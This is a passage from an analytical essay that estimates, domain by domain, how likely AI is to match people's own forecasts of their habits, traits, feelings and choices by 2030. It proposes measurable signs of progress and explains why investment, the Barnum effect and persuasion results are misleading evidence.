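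It could also come much later, because many of the obstacles have little to do with intelligence. People keep some of their thoughts and plans to themselves, and a more intelligent model can't read what nobody has recorded. Chance affects whether a couple conceives or a company closes. People also rarely repeat the decisions that matter most, so there is little data on them. Someone might have listened to 50,000 songs, but they have probably changed careers only once or twice.

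Slow feedback is another problem. A computer can check a mathematical proof as soon as a model has written it, so developers can train models on millions of attempts. But to learn whether a model correctly predicted someone's satisfaction with a new job, they have to wait a year and then persuade the person to answer. The data are also private, so researchers can't easily pool them.

General AI would help with some of this. It could conduct better interviews, find the relevant parts of a long record and run large studies cheaply. It would help little with chance events or plans a person hasn't disclosed.

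### Estimates by domain

The table gives a separate estimate for each domain because a single date would hide these differences. Each estimate is the chance that, by the end of 2030, the best AI would at least match the average person in a fair test. The estimates are judgements based on the evidence so far, not calculations from a model. They assume that AI keeps improving, that participants provide a long interview and a year of personal records, and that the AI doesn't see the participants' own answers or forecasts.

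| What the AI predicts | Human standard | Judged chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated habits, such as voting or exercise | Person's own forecast | 90% |
| Traits, checked against friends' ratings and recorded behaviour | Person's self-ratings | 75% |
| Answers to established survey questions | Two-week retest agreement | 70% |
| Enjoyment of a film or meal | Person's own forecast | 60% |
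| Feelings a year after a major life event | Person's own forecast | 60% |
| Answers about unfamiliar situations | Two-week retest agreement | 30% |
| Actions the person has planned but told nobody about | Person's own forecast | 5% |

The estimate for habits is high because simple records already predict them well. For established survey questions, a model can train on other people's answers, and the fine-tuned model in Park and colleagues' study scored only 4.3 points below the retest. The estimate for unfamiliar situations is much lower because newer models have improved so little on them.

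An AI might match people's forecasts just by knowing how others usually feel, so the 60% for life events doesn't reflect much confidence in AI's insight into individuals. A test in which the AI also predicted people's feelings more accurately than the average reaction does would be much stronger evidence of that insight.

If general AI arrives by 2029, the estimate for unfamiliar situations should rise most, perhaps to 50%. If people refuse to share their records, nearly all the estimates should fall, but the estimate for survey questions should fall least, because an interview provides most of the information a model needs. Reflective preferences aren't in the table because researchers haven't agreed on how to tell whether a prediction about them is correct.

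### Six signs of progress

Six measurements would show whether these estimates are too high or too low. Their thresholds are also judgements, chosen so that luck or a favourable scoring method could not easily explain reaching one.

| Sign | Latest reading | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head tests | Best film recommender 0.59, members 0.69 | AI wins three preregistered tests on different kinds of outcome |
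| Transfer to new situations | 38% of the gap closed, compared with 62% for current beliefs | At least 60% for both |
| Correlation across people on new questions | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Correlation across people on choices with real money | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Calibrated confidence | Not yet compared with people's own probabilities | Within 5 points of actual frequencies, and a better Brier score than the person's |
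| Newer models on fixed data | Record adds 12.4 points, up from 12.1 | 15 points |

Winning a head-to-head test is a good sign, but a stricter test is how much the AI's forecast improves when it is combined with the person's. In Chen and colleagues' study, adding the member's forecast to everything the machines had reduced the average squared error by 26%. If the reduction fell below about 5%, the AI would already have nearly all the person's useful information about the outcome. An AI could win narrowly and still fail this test, because the AI and the person might be right about different things.

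The transfer figures come from Li and colleagues' study, which had only 13 usable retests, so the first step is to repeat it with several hundred.

On new questions, a correlation of 0.50 would account for 25% of the variation between people, compared with about 4% now. A low average error would not be enough, because a model can achieve one by predicting typical answers for everybody. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality questionnaires, GPT-4 most convincingly went beyond what it would predict for anybody, but only for some traits.

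The threshold for real money is lower because people's choices in the games were less consistent. Even a perfect model of their stable tendencies would reach only about 0.66, and the threshold is half of that. A test with larger sums would be even better, since dividing $5 reveals little about most people.

A model is calibrated if events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. But if 60% of a group votes, a model that gives everyone a 60% chance of voting is perfectly calibrated even though it can't tell voters from non-voters. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to distinguish voters from non-voters. Someone using an AI's advice would particularly need to know when its forecast was more reliable than their own.

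Testing new models on fixed data should give the earliest warning, because researchers can do it within days of a model's release without recruiting new participants. They need to keep the prompts the same and average several runs, so that steadier answers don't look like better insight. They should also keep some of the data private. Peng and colleagues have published theirs, which makes their test easy to repeat, but future models may train on the answers. A sudden jump in scores on the public questions alone would suggest that a model had done so.

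### Misleading signs

Investment is a poor guide to how well AI predicts individuals. Besides Simile's $100 million, Peng and colleagues cite a report that Aaru, which also simulates people for research, raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion. These companies' customers often want to know how a market will react, which doesn't require predicting each person correctly. They may also accept less accuracy for a lower price. In Park and colleagues' study, an answer from a twin based on an interview and survey cost less than one cent, while a participant's answer in the second wave cost about 12 cents. The twin's figure excludes the cost of collecting the records, but a company can reuse those for many studies.

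Users' feeling that an AI understands them is even weaker evidence because of the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept vague descriptions as specific to themselves. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality description, taken largely from an astrology book, and told them it was their individual result from a personality test. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

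*AI and My Values* (2026) shows how hard such reactions are to interpret. A chatbot inferred people's values from casual conversations, and 25% of participants preferred its chart of their values to the one based on their own survey answers. Some may have recognised something the survey missed, while others may have liked a more flattering picture. On average, 63.6% of the AI's predictions were within one point of the person's own rating, but a guess near the middle of a short scale will often be that close. The paper concludes that, as of late 2025, AI could not yet know people's values better than they do.

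To separate insight from the Barnum effect, researchers could ask each participant to pick their own description from two, one that the AI wrote about them and one that it wrote about someone of the same age, sex and background. If participants picked correctly only half the time, the descriptions would contain nothing specific to the individual, however accurate they felt.

Persuasion is misleading for a similar reason, because a good argument can work on many people at once. Gal describes a Facebook campaign for a beauty product that used people's Likes to match advertisements to their personalities. About 1.5 in every 10,000 people who saw the matched advertisements bought the product, compared with 1 in 10,000 who saw other advertisements. That 50% increase in sales may be worth paying for, but a forecast that any particular person would buy would still have been wrong more than 99.9%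 of the time. To test whether persuasion depends on knowing the individual, researchers could compare how people respond to messages an AI wrote for them with how others respond to messages it wrote for a stranger.

Rising accuracy can also be misleading if people have started to act on the predictions, as some of Naito and Shirado's participants did. This will matter more as personal assistants spread, because more people will see predictions about themselves and more of their choices will follow an assistant's suggestions.
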